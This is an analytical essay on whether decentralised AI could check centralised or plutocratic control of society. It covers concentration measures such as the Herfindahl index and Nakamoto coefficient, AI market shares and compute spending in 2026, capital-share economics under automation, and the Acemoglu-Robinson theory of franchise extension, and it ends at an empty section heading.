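# Conditions under which decentralised AI could resist centralised control of society

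## What decentralised AI and centralised control are

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) is built on models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers called weights. Computers adjust these weights during training on text, images and other data. A few companies train the most capable models, called frontier models, and most people use them only through those companies' services. In decentralised AI, by contrast, many independent parties control the hardware, training, weights, operation or rules, so that no single party can direct or stop the whole system.

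Advocates of decentralised AI hope that it would keep any one actor from gaining centralised control of society. Centralised control means that one actor (such as a state or a company) or a small coordinated group can decide what everyone else may do, without effective checks. It is plutocratic control when this power comes from owning wealth, such as capital, chips or tokens that carry votes.

Concentrated AI and centralised control can each exist without the other. A single firm could supply all the AI in a country and still answer to courts and an elected parliament, so it would lack centralised control in the sense above. A government with a loyal police force could rule unchecked even if every household ran its own model. Anyone who expects dispersing AI to prevent centralised control therefore has to explain how it would do so.

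### The layers of an AI system

An AI system has several layers, and each can be concentrated or dispersed regardless of the others.

| Layer | What it is | Concentrated | Dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The processors that do the arithmetic | One manufacturer supplies everyone | Unrelated manufacturers sell interchangeable parts |
| Data centres | Buildings, power and cabling for the chips | A few cloud companies rent out most machines | Firms, universities and households run their own |
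| Training | The computation that sets the weights | One company does it on its own site | Many parties contribute data or machines |
| Weights | The finished model | The developer keeps the only copy | Anyone can download a copy |
| Inference | Running the model to produce answers or actions | Every request goes to one company | Users run the model themselves or choose among hosts |
| Agents | AI systems that act over many steps, such as buying, coding or negotiating | One firm operates them for everybody | People and organisations operate their own |
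| Rules | Who may join, what counts as valid work, how the system changes | A board or founder decides | Many participants decide and none has a majority |

When people run downloaded models on their own laptops, inference is dispersed, but the weights may come from one company's training run and the processors from one of very few manufacturers. Conversely, thousands of volunteers could train a model together and then give one foundation the only copy and control over every decision about it.

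Research on blockchains has taken this way of thinking furthest. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share without a central bookkeeper. In *SoK*, a systematisation of that research, Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias (2022) divide a blockchain into eight layers, from hardware up to governance and geography. For each layer they ask what the deciding resource is, who controls it, and which property of the system fails if too few parties do. Control of the same resource can be dispersed at one layer and concentrated at another. Bitcoin's computing power, for example, may belong to many operators while most of their machines come from one manufacturer or are hosted by one cloud provider. A fault or hidden back door at that supplier would then affect all of those machines.

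Ovezik and colleagues turn this into a pass-or-fail test. A system fails if a single legal person (an individual, a company or a foundation) controls enough of any layer to break one of the properties that matter. For a ledger, those properties include keeping one agreed record and continuing to process transactions. An AI network would need its own list, which might include keeping the service running, preventing secret changes to how the model behaves, and keeping requests private. One chokepoint, a part of the system that everything else depends on and that few parties control, is enough to fail the test.

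Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are often called decentralised without further explanation. The developer cannot recall published copies, so a holder with enough computing power can keep using the model or retrain it for a new purpose. Publication thoroughly disperses the weights layer, but it does not hand over the training data or the data centre, and the developer alone decides whether to publish a successor. Holders have no claim on future models, which matters because open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones. In *AI and Trust* (2023), an essay on his site Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier defines a public model as one that the public builds for itself, with political accountability and universal access. He says that an open-source model, which the public may only examine and modify, falls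 short of this.

### Machines, owners and logic

The most widely used vocabulary for these differences comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, who in 2017 split decentralisation into three dimensions. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (Axelsen, Jensen and Ross, 2022) summarises the architectural dimension as the number of computers in a system, the political dimension as the number of people or organisations that control those computers, and the logical dimension as whether the system's interface and data structures form one object or many. A public blockchain typically has many computers and many controllers, but it is logically centralised because all participants must agree on a single state of the ledger.

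Łukasz Jonak, an analyst at the University of Warsaw's DELab, describes a system that is decentralised in its architecture but not in its political control. A company sells a blockchain as a cloud service and runs its nodes in several data centres. It can switch off every node, and it can read any stored data that customers have not encrypted. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) want blockchains to act as a counterweight to large AI companies, but in *Counterweights and Complementarities* they reach the same conclusion about AI, that using a blockchain does not by itself decentralise anything because the outcome depends on design and governance.

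Logical centralisation is easy to overlook in AI. Suppose ten thousand people each run a private copy of the same open-weight model. In Buterin's terms, their system is architecturally and politically decentralised, because the copies run on separate machines and have separate owners. But the copies all have the same weights, so a bias or back door from the original training is in every one, and they can all fail at once.

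Writers disagree about whether all three dimensions should be called decentralisation. a16z's *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, a reply to Buterin from a venture capital firm that invests in such networks, uses the word only for the structure of power, because computer science already has terms such as "redundant" and "fault tolerant" for the architectural sense. *SoK: Uncentralisable Ledgers* (2018), a survey of ledgers for voting, likewise defines political centralisation as one authority making the decisions, even if the system is technically distributed. This narrower usage is the right one for the question of who can control society. The number of machines still matters, but mainly because it affects how hard they are to seize or disable.

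AI researchers often use "decentralised" more loosely. In federated learning, a common training method, each hospital or phone trains on its own data and sends only updates to a central server, which merges them into one model. Many papers call this decentralised because the data stay where they are. Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026), in *Defining Decentralization*, point out that the same layout, a star with one hub, is centralised under the classification in the engineer Paul Baran's classic work on communication networks. Singh, Lu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab similarly object in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*. They distinguish between decentralised data, computation and coordination, and observe that whoever runs the hub in federated learning keeps control of access.

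Szeląg and colleagues find no agreed definition of decentralisation in computer science. They propose that anyone calling something decentralised should specify the subject (what is supposed to be decentralised) and the anchor (with respect to what, such as ownership or authority). For example, a training run can be spread across a hundred sites and still be centralised with respect to ownership. Without an anchor, the claim that something is decentralised is neither definitely true nor definitely false, and a good deal of marketing depends on leaving the anchor out.

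### Measuring concentration

Two simple measures show how concentrated a layer is. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares, as defined in lecture slides from CoReLab, a laboratory at the National Technical University of Athens. It equals 1 when one party holds everything and 1/n when n parties hold equal shares. The Nakamoto coefficient, which Srinivasan and Lee proposed in *Quantifying Decentralization*, is the minimum number of entities that together reach 51 percent of a resource. The University of Edinburgh's *Consensus Layer* page puts the threshold at more than 50 percent.

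Take a network with nine validators, the participants that check other participants' work and decide what the network accepts. One holds 30 percent of the voting power, the next three hold 20, 15 and 10 percent, and five hold 5 percent each. The Herfindahl index is

0.30² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 5 × 0.05² = 0.175.

The two largest validators reach exactly half, which is not a majority, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 3. Now suppose that one owner stands behind the two largest. Nothing changes in the machine room, where nine validators still run, but the list of owners has one holder with 50 percent:

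| Measure | Nine separate owners | One owner behind the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl index | 0.175 | 0.295 |
| Equal owners that would give the same index | about 5.7 | about 3.4 |
| Nakamoto coefficient (more than half) | 3 | 2 |
| Owners needed to reach one third | 2 | 1 |

The last row matters because blocking a network's decisions does not always take a majority. Standard results on agreement among unreliable parties give no guarantee once hostile participants make up a third of the total. If a network counts votes by holdings and uses an agreement method with this limit, the concealed owner could halt decisions alone, even with a coefficient of 2. Srinivasan and Lee allow for this by letting the threshold vary with the resource.

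One owner can run many machines, and neither formula can detect hidden ownership. In a permissionless network, which anyone may join without approval, one party can pose as many participants to gain votes or rewards, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Such a network's self-reported figures are therefore upper limits on its decentralisation.

A system also has more than one resource, so Srinivasan and Lee compute the coefficient for each essential subsystem and take the lowest. In their data from July 2017, Bitcoin and Ethereum both scored 1, despite the many people who ran the networks, because a single program dominated each. In Ethereum's case, 76 percent of clients used one codebase, geth. They admit that the score depends on which subsystems count as essential. If the list includes the role of founder and spokesman, which Buterin holds, Ethereum scores 1 automatically. An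 AI network that ran on one manufacturer's chips would also score 1 if the list included chips, however many people joined it, and there seems to be no good reason to leave them off.

### The thesis of its advocates

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who heads the blockchain-based AI network SingularityNET, has argued for decentralised AI longer and more fully than most. He focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. In *The crusade against the oligopolies*, he says he wants a vast network of people to control thinking machines "in a democratic and intensely participatory way", and describes SingularityNET as a protocol for connecting AI agents in a network that nobody owns. He calls this by far the best chance for AGI that develops mostly in cooperation with humanity.

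Goertzel's argument starts from a game analysed by the economist Per Molander, in which players bet against each other repeatedly. Molander found that players with larger reserves can take good but risky bets that the others must pass up, so a small lucky lead compounds until one player owns nearly everything. Goertzel believes that large technology companies have already won the existing game in this way, and concludes that challengers have to change the rules through new forms of money and organisation. Vedomosti's *Безработица и голод* (July 2026) reported that he described the race between countries as an oligopoly of data and computing power, and that he expected a breakthrough from pooling specialists and servers around the world.

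The abstract of his March 2026 talk, Southern California Linux Expo's *The Path to Robust deAGI* (2026), states that the network's tokens, dedicated blockchain and community-owned clouds of processors can keep AGI from being captured "by any single corporation or state". Participants would vote on important upgrades, and communities would have tools to audit and constrain what the AGI does. Turner (2026), in *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders*, reports that the Sentient Foundation, a nonprofit with a $42 million programme for open-source AGI, similarly argues that a handful of corporations should not control the future of intelligence.

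The case does not depend on the present leaders of AI being bad people. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to slow down. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, replied that it is a mistake to think that AGI must get into the right hands. He argues that people, companies and nations become grandiose and self-protective under competitive pressure, and reports that this has happened to him. This is a better argument than one that blames bad leaders, but it also applies to the founders and large token holders of a decentralised network.

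Goertzel grants that decentralisation is not good in itself and can work worse than centralisation, and that token schemes rarely behave as their designers expect once real businesses are involved. He also heads a network that would gain if his thesis were accepted. The thesis contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that nobody owns or controls the network, which the measures above can test. The second is about the network's effect on everyone outside it, and a high Nakamoto coefficient is not evidence for that.

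### Surviving, preventing and dominating

Advocates also switch between three aims without saying so. The most modest is to survive beside centralised AI. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin stresses real usability and decentralization over winning 'next meta'* (2026) reports Buterin urging developers to build applications that keep working despite censorship, outside interference and the departure of their own makers. He was talking about Ethereum, but an AI network with a few thousand private computers and loyal users could meet the same standard, even in a country where one company or ministry makes every other important decision.

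Preventing anyone from gaining control requires more, but it does not require decentralised AI to win. Decentralised AI would have to leave enough people with a usable alternative that nobody could rule them by withholding or directing AI, and courts, elections and competing firms could help. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* summarises an essay in which Buterin, who has a wider programme of defensive technology, takes this position. He treats protection against concentrated power as a key to safe technological progress, and he counts the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society among the powers that people fear.

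Goertzel sometimes wants decentralised networks to dominate. He writes that they should matter more than mega-corporations in controlling the infrastructure of AI. To achieve this, the networks would have to beat the frontier companies on quality or price. But if a society came to depend on one network, whoever gained a majority inside it would have centralised control. Several middling networks with different owners might prevent this better than a single dominant network.

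### Four supports of trust

All three aims require strangers to cooperate at a distance, and many of them will be software agents. In *Liars and Outliers* (2012), Schneier described four systems that induce people to behave in a trustworthy way: innate morals, concern for reputation, law, and security technologies that constrain behaviour. Morals and reputation work from person to person, and they are why one can trust a friend to carry a parcel across town. Law and security technology support what he calls social trust, which is only confidence that a stranger will behave predictably. Social trust makes a worldwide delivery company possible.

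Schneier claims that morals and reputation scale poorly, while law and security technology scale well but have drawbacks, because rules that work for millions of strangers have to ignore context and they build in bias. If he is right, a large decentralised network cannot rely on its members' morals or reputations, and needs law and security technology. But law comes from governments, which in Schneier's view exist to create social trust, and a government may be the actor that the network is meant to resist. The network would then have to rely on security technology more than he had to assume.

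One of his examples complicates the division. Driving a taxi used to be among the most dangerous jobs in the United States, and he credits Uber with changing that through constant surveillance and star ratings. Star ratings are a form of reputation, and they work here among millions of strangers because one company keeps the record. For anyone who wants to build a network that nobody owns, it is an open question whether reputation can work at that scale without a single record-keeper.

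## Economic pressures towards concentrated ownership

Goertzel took his argument that an early lead compounds from a betting game. Economists who study AI reach a similar conclusion from the industry's costs. Their argument has five steps:

1. A model's capability rises with the compute, or processing power, that goes into it.
2. Most of the cost of a leading model is fixed, so the developer pays it once, however many customers turn up.
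3. When fixed costs are high and serving one more customer is cheap, the market has room for only a few sellers.
4. Those sellers spend their profits on the next, larger round of compute, and challengers cannot keep up.
5. If AI replaces human labour, income moves from workers to the owners of capital.

Steps 1 to 4 would leave AI with a few owners, and step 5 would make those owners far richer than everyone else.

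In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one seller can supply it more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition among less capable models. Their *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) describes fierce competition among the leading developers too, but warns that one of them could come to dominate the market, or that firms could extend their power by owning their suppliers and distributors.

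More compute makes AI models more capable, but the returns diminish as spending grows. In the usual scaling laws, a model's prediction error falls as a small power of the compute used in training, so each further reduction of the same proportion requires multiplying the compute. A poorly funded challenger therefore cannot catch up by adding a little compute, but the leader also gets less for each additional dollar. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less compute, so a lead bought with hardware does not last, and open-weight models have remained competitive while trailing the frontier.

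### Fixed costs and the number of sellers

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on a model and then $1 on each unit of service. Its average cost per unit is $5 billion divided by the number of units sold, plus $1.

| Units sold | Development cost per unit | Average cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| 5 billion | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 2 billion | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| 1 billion | $5.00 | $6.00 |

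If a model costs $5 billion to develop and each unit has a marginal cost of $1, a firm that sells 10 billion units at $2 makes a profit of $5 billion, enough to develop another model of the same size. A rival that sells 1 billion units of an equally good model at that price loses $4 billion. If competition pushes the price down to $1, every firm loses its whole development budget, so some have to leave the market or find a way to charge more.

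The number of equal firms that can break even is at most (P − 1) × Q / F, where P is the price in dollars, Q is the total number of units sold and F is the fixed cost. At a price of $2 and total sales of 10 billion units, two firms can survive. If sales grew to 100 billion units and nothing else changed, twenty could. A growing market should therefore become less concentrated unless fixed costs also rise. In AI they do, because developers choose how much to spend on a better model, and a bigger market justifies spending more. The economist John Sutton called these endogenous sunk costs and showed that they can keep an industry concentrated however large its market becomes.

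Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing shows that the company took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The outlet estimates that at least another $5.93 billion of computing went into training, research and internal use. After serving costs, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Deducting partner fees and marketing as well brings the 85 cents down to 66.

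These accounts broadly fit the model, but also show its limits. Development is a recurring expense, since a leading AI model may be out of date within months. Serving one more customer is cheap only while the company has spare machines. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, and that the extra capacity it buys at short notice usually costs more per unit. When a leading company runs out of machines, some of its customers have to go elsewhere, which gives rivals an opening that the simple calculation leaves out.

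### Who pays for the next round

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Most of the third-quarter money went on chips and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

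Profits no longer cover these bills. According to the same report, the combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of Amazon, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. Of the four companies, only Microsoft stayed positive. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta planned to issue $95 billion with backing from chip makers.

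The specialised developers rely on investors even more. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth roughly $800 billion. It estimates that the five contracts with the largest stated values would alone cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. That is more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at the second quarter's pace. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to accounts that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats as reported rather than officially filed.

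Step 4 therefore needs correcting. So far, firms have paid for more of the next round with money they raised than with profits. This makes the leaders less secure than the original argument implies, because a newcomer without profits can overtake them if investors believe in it. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of only $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025. Investors can also lose confidence. The four large companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after reporting their third-quarter results. But only a few firms can seek the sums required, and a volunteer network cannot.

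Raising money from the public spreads ownership of an AI company but not necessarily control, so millions of people could own the stock and have no say over the model. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share.

### Market shares, and who holds them

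Menlo Ventures' *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (December 2025) estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 40, 27 and 21 percent of what businesses spend on language models, mostly bought through interfaces that let a company's own software call the model. Menlo, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, combined a survey of about 500 decision-makers at American companies with its own model of the market. Writers on AI concentration often repeat that the three companies hold 88 percent of the business market, but that total covers neither consumers nor all uses of AI.

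It is also out of date. In Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), the three shares add up to 95 percent. The indices in this table are the concentration measures defined earlier, calculated from Menlo's figures.

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 9% |
| The three together | 69% | 88% | 95% |
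| Herfindahl index, counting only these three | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On these estimates, one company now takes more than half of the spending. On Menlo's broader measure, which covers everything businesses spend on deploying AI, the three companies' share rose from 50 to 69 percent in a year.

Other surveys rank the companies differently. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI's share of corporate spending at about 56 percent. In a survey of 162 companies reported in Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026), 33 percent named OpenAI as their main platform for AI agents, 24 percent named Google and 11 percent named Anthropic. Payment records from the corporate card company Ramp do not depend on anyone's memory. In June 2026, 42.4 percent of American businesses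 in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 39.5 percent paid OpenAI, according to Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Which company leads depends on what each source measures, but the same few companies come up each time.

### Turnover, prices and new entrants

OpenAI's share of the business market halved after 2023, from 50 to 25 percent by the middle of 2025, according to estimates in Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025). If early leads compounded as they do in Molander's game, OpenAI should have extended its lead over that period. Anthropic's share of American businesses rose from 12.9 to 41 percent in the year to May 2026, according to the Ramp figures in Világgazdaság's *A semmiből jött, de totálisan felforgatta az AI-piacot* (2026). Google's share of the market Menlo measures then fell by more than half within a year.

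One theory of automatic lock-in holds that users' data improve a model, which attracts more users, who supply more data. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates this loop at different strengths to find when a market with several competing firms becomes a monopoly. The speed with which customers moved to Anthropic suggests that the loop has not been strong enough to cause this, at least among businesses. But the lead has changed hands among companies that were all in the race by 2023, which is evidence of competition between them but little evidence about whether outsiders can join.

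Prices have fallen as well. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports from Menlo's data that businesses paid an average of $0.13 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) for open models in 2026, about a third of the price a year before. Closed models averaged about $0.70. These averages cover a changing mix of models, so they are only a rough guide to the price of a fixed capability. Cost per task is a better guide. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, because it has a lower price and is more efficient.

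It also says it preserved its margins in doing this, so cheaper AI does not have to mean smaller profits for the leader. On a service from the software company Vercel that lets developers switch easily between models, Anthropic charged 4.4 times the average price per token in July 2026 and still took 65.1 percent of the money, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. Many buyers will evidently pay more for the best model even when they could easily use a cheap one. Competition between the leaders may restrain them more than cheap models do. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI was considering large price cuts, partly because of competition from Anthropic.

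New firms have entered most successfully with open-weight models. At the end of 2025, Meta's Llama was the open model that American businesses used most, and Chinese models made up roughly a tenth of their open-model use. By September 2026, Chinese developers received 89 percent of the money that businesses spent on open models, including 61 percent for Moonshot AI's Kimi, while Llama's share had fallen to 7 percent. Open models rose from 11 to 19 percent of the tokens that businesses used, but fell from 6 to 4 percent of spending because they are so cheap.

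Revenue from 4 percent of the market seems unlikely to cover frontier training, so these developers need other income or patient backers. They have not displaced the leaders either. Econ Lab found that only 5.8 percent of businesses that spend on AI paid for platforms serving many different models in June 2026, and 96.4 percent of the businesses using them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. It uses spending on these platforms as an imperfect proxy for adoption of open and Chinese models.

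However, the 19 percent matters more than the 4 percent for resisting central control. A company that already runs part of its work on an open model has a fallback if its main supplier raises prices or cuts it off. The fallback only has to be good enough for the company's needs.

### Chips, clouds and the Hugging Face purchase

Chip design is more concentrated than model development. Nvidia designs more than half of the graphics processors that run AI data centres, according to an estimate in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products and kept 74.8 percent of its total revenue after production costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A margin that high would normally attract competitors, but a smaller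 chip company would have to outbid Nvidia for some of the same parts. Nvidia has committed to buying $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, mostly because of long-term contracts for memory.

Nvidia's customers are nevertheless looking for alternatives. Anthropic runs its models on processors from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google, and Google's TPUs are the largest item in its future contracts. This makes Nvidia less of a chokepoint but does less to disperse ownership, because Amazon and Google also own huge clouds and compete with their own customers in AI. Nvidia's sales to buyers other than the largest cloud companies are a little more encouraging. They grew by 195 percent in a year to $47.5 billion, while sales to the largest cloud companies grew by 71 percent.

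In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish and download open models. Eighteen million developers use the site, which hosts over three million models. The price is about $12.93 billion, which Nvidia earned in about eighteen days of its latest quarter. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest* reports that up to about $1 billion of the price is for keeping staff. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

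Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia hardware. Critics replied that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models on the site run fastest on its own chips. Huang resigned on 12 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, so someone else will decide what the promise means in practice. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

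The purchase would probably bring less power than owning the chips. Nvidia could not recall copies that people have already downloaded, and developers can publish the same files elsewhere. But an owner could favour some models in search results, charge for traffic or let support for rival chips deteriorate, and most users would notice only that one option worked better. A change of owner can also cut users off indirectly, by prompting suppliers to withdraw. After Elon Musk's SpaceX bought the parent company of the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models there from November 2026 because it could not be sure that the new owner would respect its contract.

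### A few competing firms or one controller

These figures do not show that one actor controls AI. A high market share is weak evidence even of power over prices. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the industry's supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, and that each market has to be judged separately. Anthropic's 55 percent of business spending would become something like control only if its customers could not leave, and the last three years suggest that they can.

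If three firms compete to supply frontier AI, a person refused by one can go to another. A person or town would lose access only if all three refused, whether by agreement, under orders or because they depended on the same supplier. So people are much freer with a few firms than with a monopoly, though a few firms can coordinate more easily than fifty could.

The leading firms also have financial ties to one another. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and both they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times. Payments to Microsoft made up close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025. Anthropic has a contract to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceXAI, which develops rival models. From early 2027, either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice.

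Anthropic buys from enough suppliers that no single one could easily shut it down. A few cloud companies acting together could shut down Anthropic or almost any other developer. By Ovezik and colleagues' weakest-layer test, the number of independent model developers therefore overstates how dispersed AI is. These companies have strong commercial reasons not to act together, but a state might give them stronger reasons to do so.

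### If machines replace workers

Ownership of AI would matter far more if AI did most of the work. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily capital (here machines) can take the place of labour. It measures the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1 percent dearer relative to capital. A standard formula for output Y from capital K and labour L is

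Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets capital's weight. If capital and labour each earn what their last unit adds to output, the ratio of capital income to labour income is

a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ).

When σ is below one, the exponent is negative, and capital owners' share of income falls as capital accumulates. When σ is above one, their share rises. The table starts from an economy in which capital earns a third of all income.

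| Elasticity σ | Capital share with 10 times the capital per worker | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 83% |

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, 2025) bases its forecast on this difference. Thomas Piketty had argued that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital and labour complemented each other. When there are too few workers to use extra hammers, the hammers lose value and the workers' labour gains value, which limits inequality. Machines that need no workers remove this limit. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell argues that full automation would make capital and labour gross substitutes (σ above one).

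A rising capital share does not by itself make workers poorer. If σ is 2 and capital grows tenfold, wages in the formula rise by 72 percent and capital income grows more than fivefold. Workers can buy more than before, but they are less able to compete with owners wherever the outcome depends on money, such as in lobbying or bidding for chips. Full automation is worse for workers, because nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job.

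A rising capital share does not create a plutocracy if everybody owns capital, which is why some reformers propose wider share ownership. Trammell and Patel instead expect ownership to become concentrated. In Patel's summary of their essay, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors end up controlling all the galaxies. Small differences in returns produce large differences in wealth over generations. After fifty years, a fortune growing at 8 percent a year is 47 times as large, while one growing at 5 percent is 11 times as large. Trammell adds that the best returns increasingly go to investors in private companies, whose shares ordinary savers cannot easily buy. Anthropic, for example, was already reportedly valued at $1.5–2 trillion when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, so its early backers had collected most of the gain.

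The essay proposes a worldwide progressive tax on capital, which it calls "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". The economist Brian Albrecht questions both this and the claim that labour's share will go to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he complains that the debate mixes up several issues, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

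AI hardware ages quickly, so its owners may have much less to accumulate than their gross income suggests. Suppose that capital earns 61 percent of output but replacing worn-out chips takes 30 percent of output. The owners then keep 31 of the remaining 70 percent, or 44 percent of net income. Faster wear delays Trammell and Patel's outcome but does not rule it out.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, makes two broader objections, summarised in Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. One is that people found new and valuable work after most of them were no longer needed on farms. This is a good reason to doubt that full automation will arrive, but it offers little reassurance if it does, because machines that can do every job could also do the new ones.

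His other, more damaging objection is that it is contradictory to imagine AI dominating everything while property law continues undisturbed. A share certificate is a claim that courts and police have to enforce. If machines did the enforcing, an investor who owned a tenth of them but could not direct any would get paid only as long as whoever directed them chose to honour the claim.

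## Political control when rulers need fewer people

A ruler who wants to override property rights needs many police officers, judges and clerks to cooperate. Several writers on AI think this dependence has been one of the main checks on rulers and worry that machines could end it. Their worry draws on a theory about why ruling groups shared power.

### The bargain behind the vote

In the nineteenth century, rich minorities in much of Europe gave the vote to poorer people, who then used it to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich did this to make a promise believable. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can offer them money, but the poor know that the rich will have no reason to keep paying once the threat has passed. The vote solves this problem because it lets the poor set taxes themselves in later years. The Royal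 Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded both men a share of that year's economics prize, thinks a similar commitment problem explains why harmful institutions often last.

In the model, revolt is possible in any given year with probability q. A revolt always succeeds but destroys part of the economy. When revolt is possible, the rich can do nothing, pay the poor for as long as the threat lasts, or extend the vote.

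Suppose that four-fifths of the people are poor and earn 1 each, while average income is 4. Taxes cannot exceed 40 percent, because people would switch to untaxed work at home, and a revolt would leave 30 percent of output for the poor to share. If next year's income counts for 90 percent as much as this year's, a poor person can expect the following:

| What happens | Average yearly income of a poor person |
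|---|---|
| The rich do nothing | 1.00 |
| The rich pay only in threatening years, 10% of the time | 1.23 |
| The poor revolt | 1.50 |
| The rich pay only in threatening years, 50% of the time | 1.66 |
| The rich extend the vote | 2.20 |

Temporary payments are worth 2.2 − 1.08(1 − q) a year to the poor, where q is the chance of a threat of revolt in a given year. If q is below about 35 percent, the poor would get more by revolting, so the rich have to extend the vote. If threats come more often, the poor can expect further payments soon, and the rich can keep power. Well-organised workers can threaten revolt more often, so, surprisingly, they are less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state long before it became a democracy in 1919.

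The history fits the theory fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first great electoral reform in 1831, told parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots broke out in Hyde Park a year before the 1867 reform, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands made democratic reforms after the French and German revolutions of 1848.

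Acemoglu and Robinson also consider three other explanations for why elites extended the vote. If Enlightenment ideas had persuaded them, Germany and Sweden should not have taken so much longer than Britain and France. Competition between parties is a poor explanation for Britain's 1867 reform, because the Conservatives who passed it lost the next election. Pressure from the middle class is also unlikely, because most of the middle class did not want workers to vote. But Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values probably explain why British women got the vote, because the suffragettes never threatened a revolution. This exception is important for the future, because people may go on defending a right they think is fair after they have lost the bargaining power that won it.

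### What machines change

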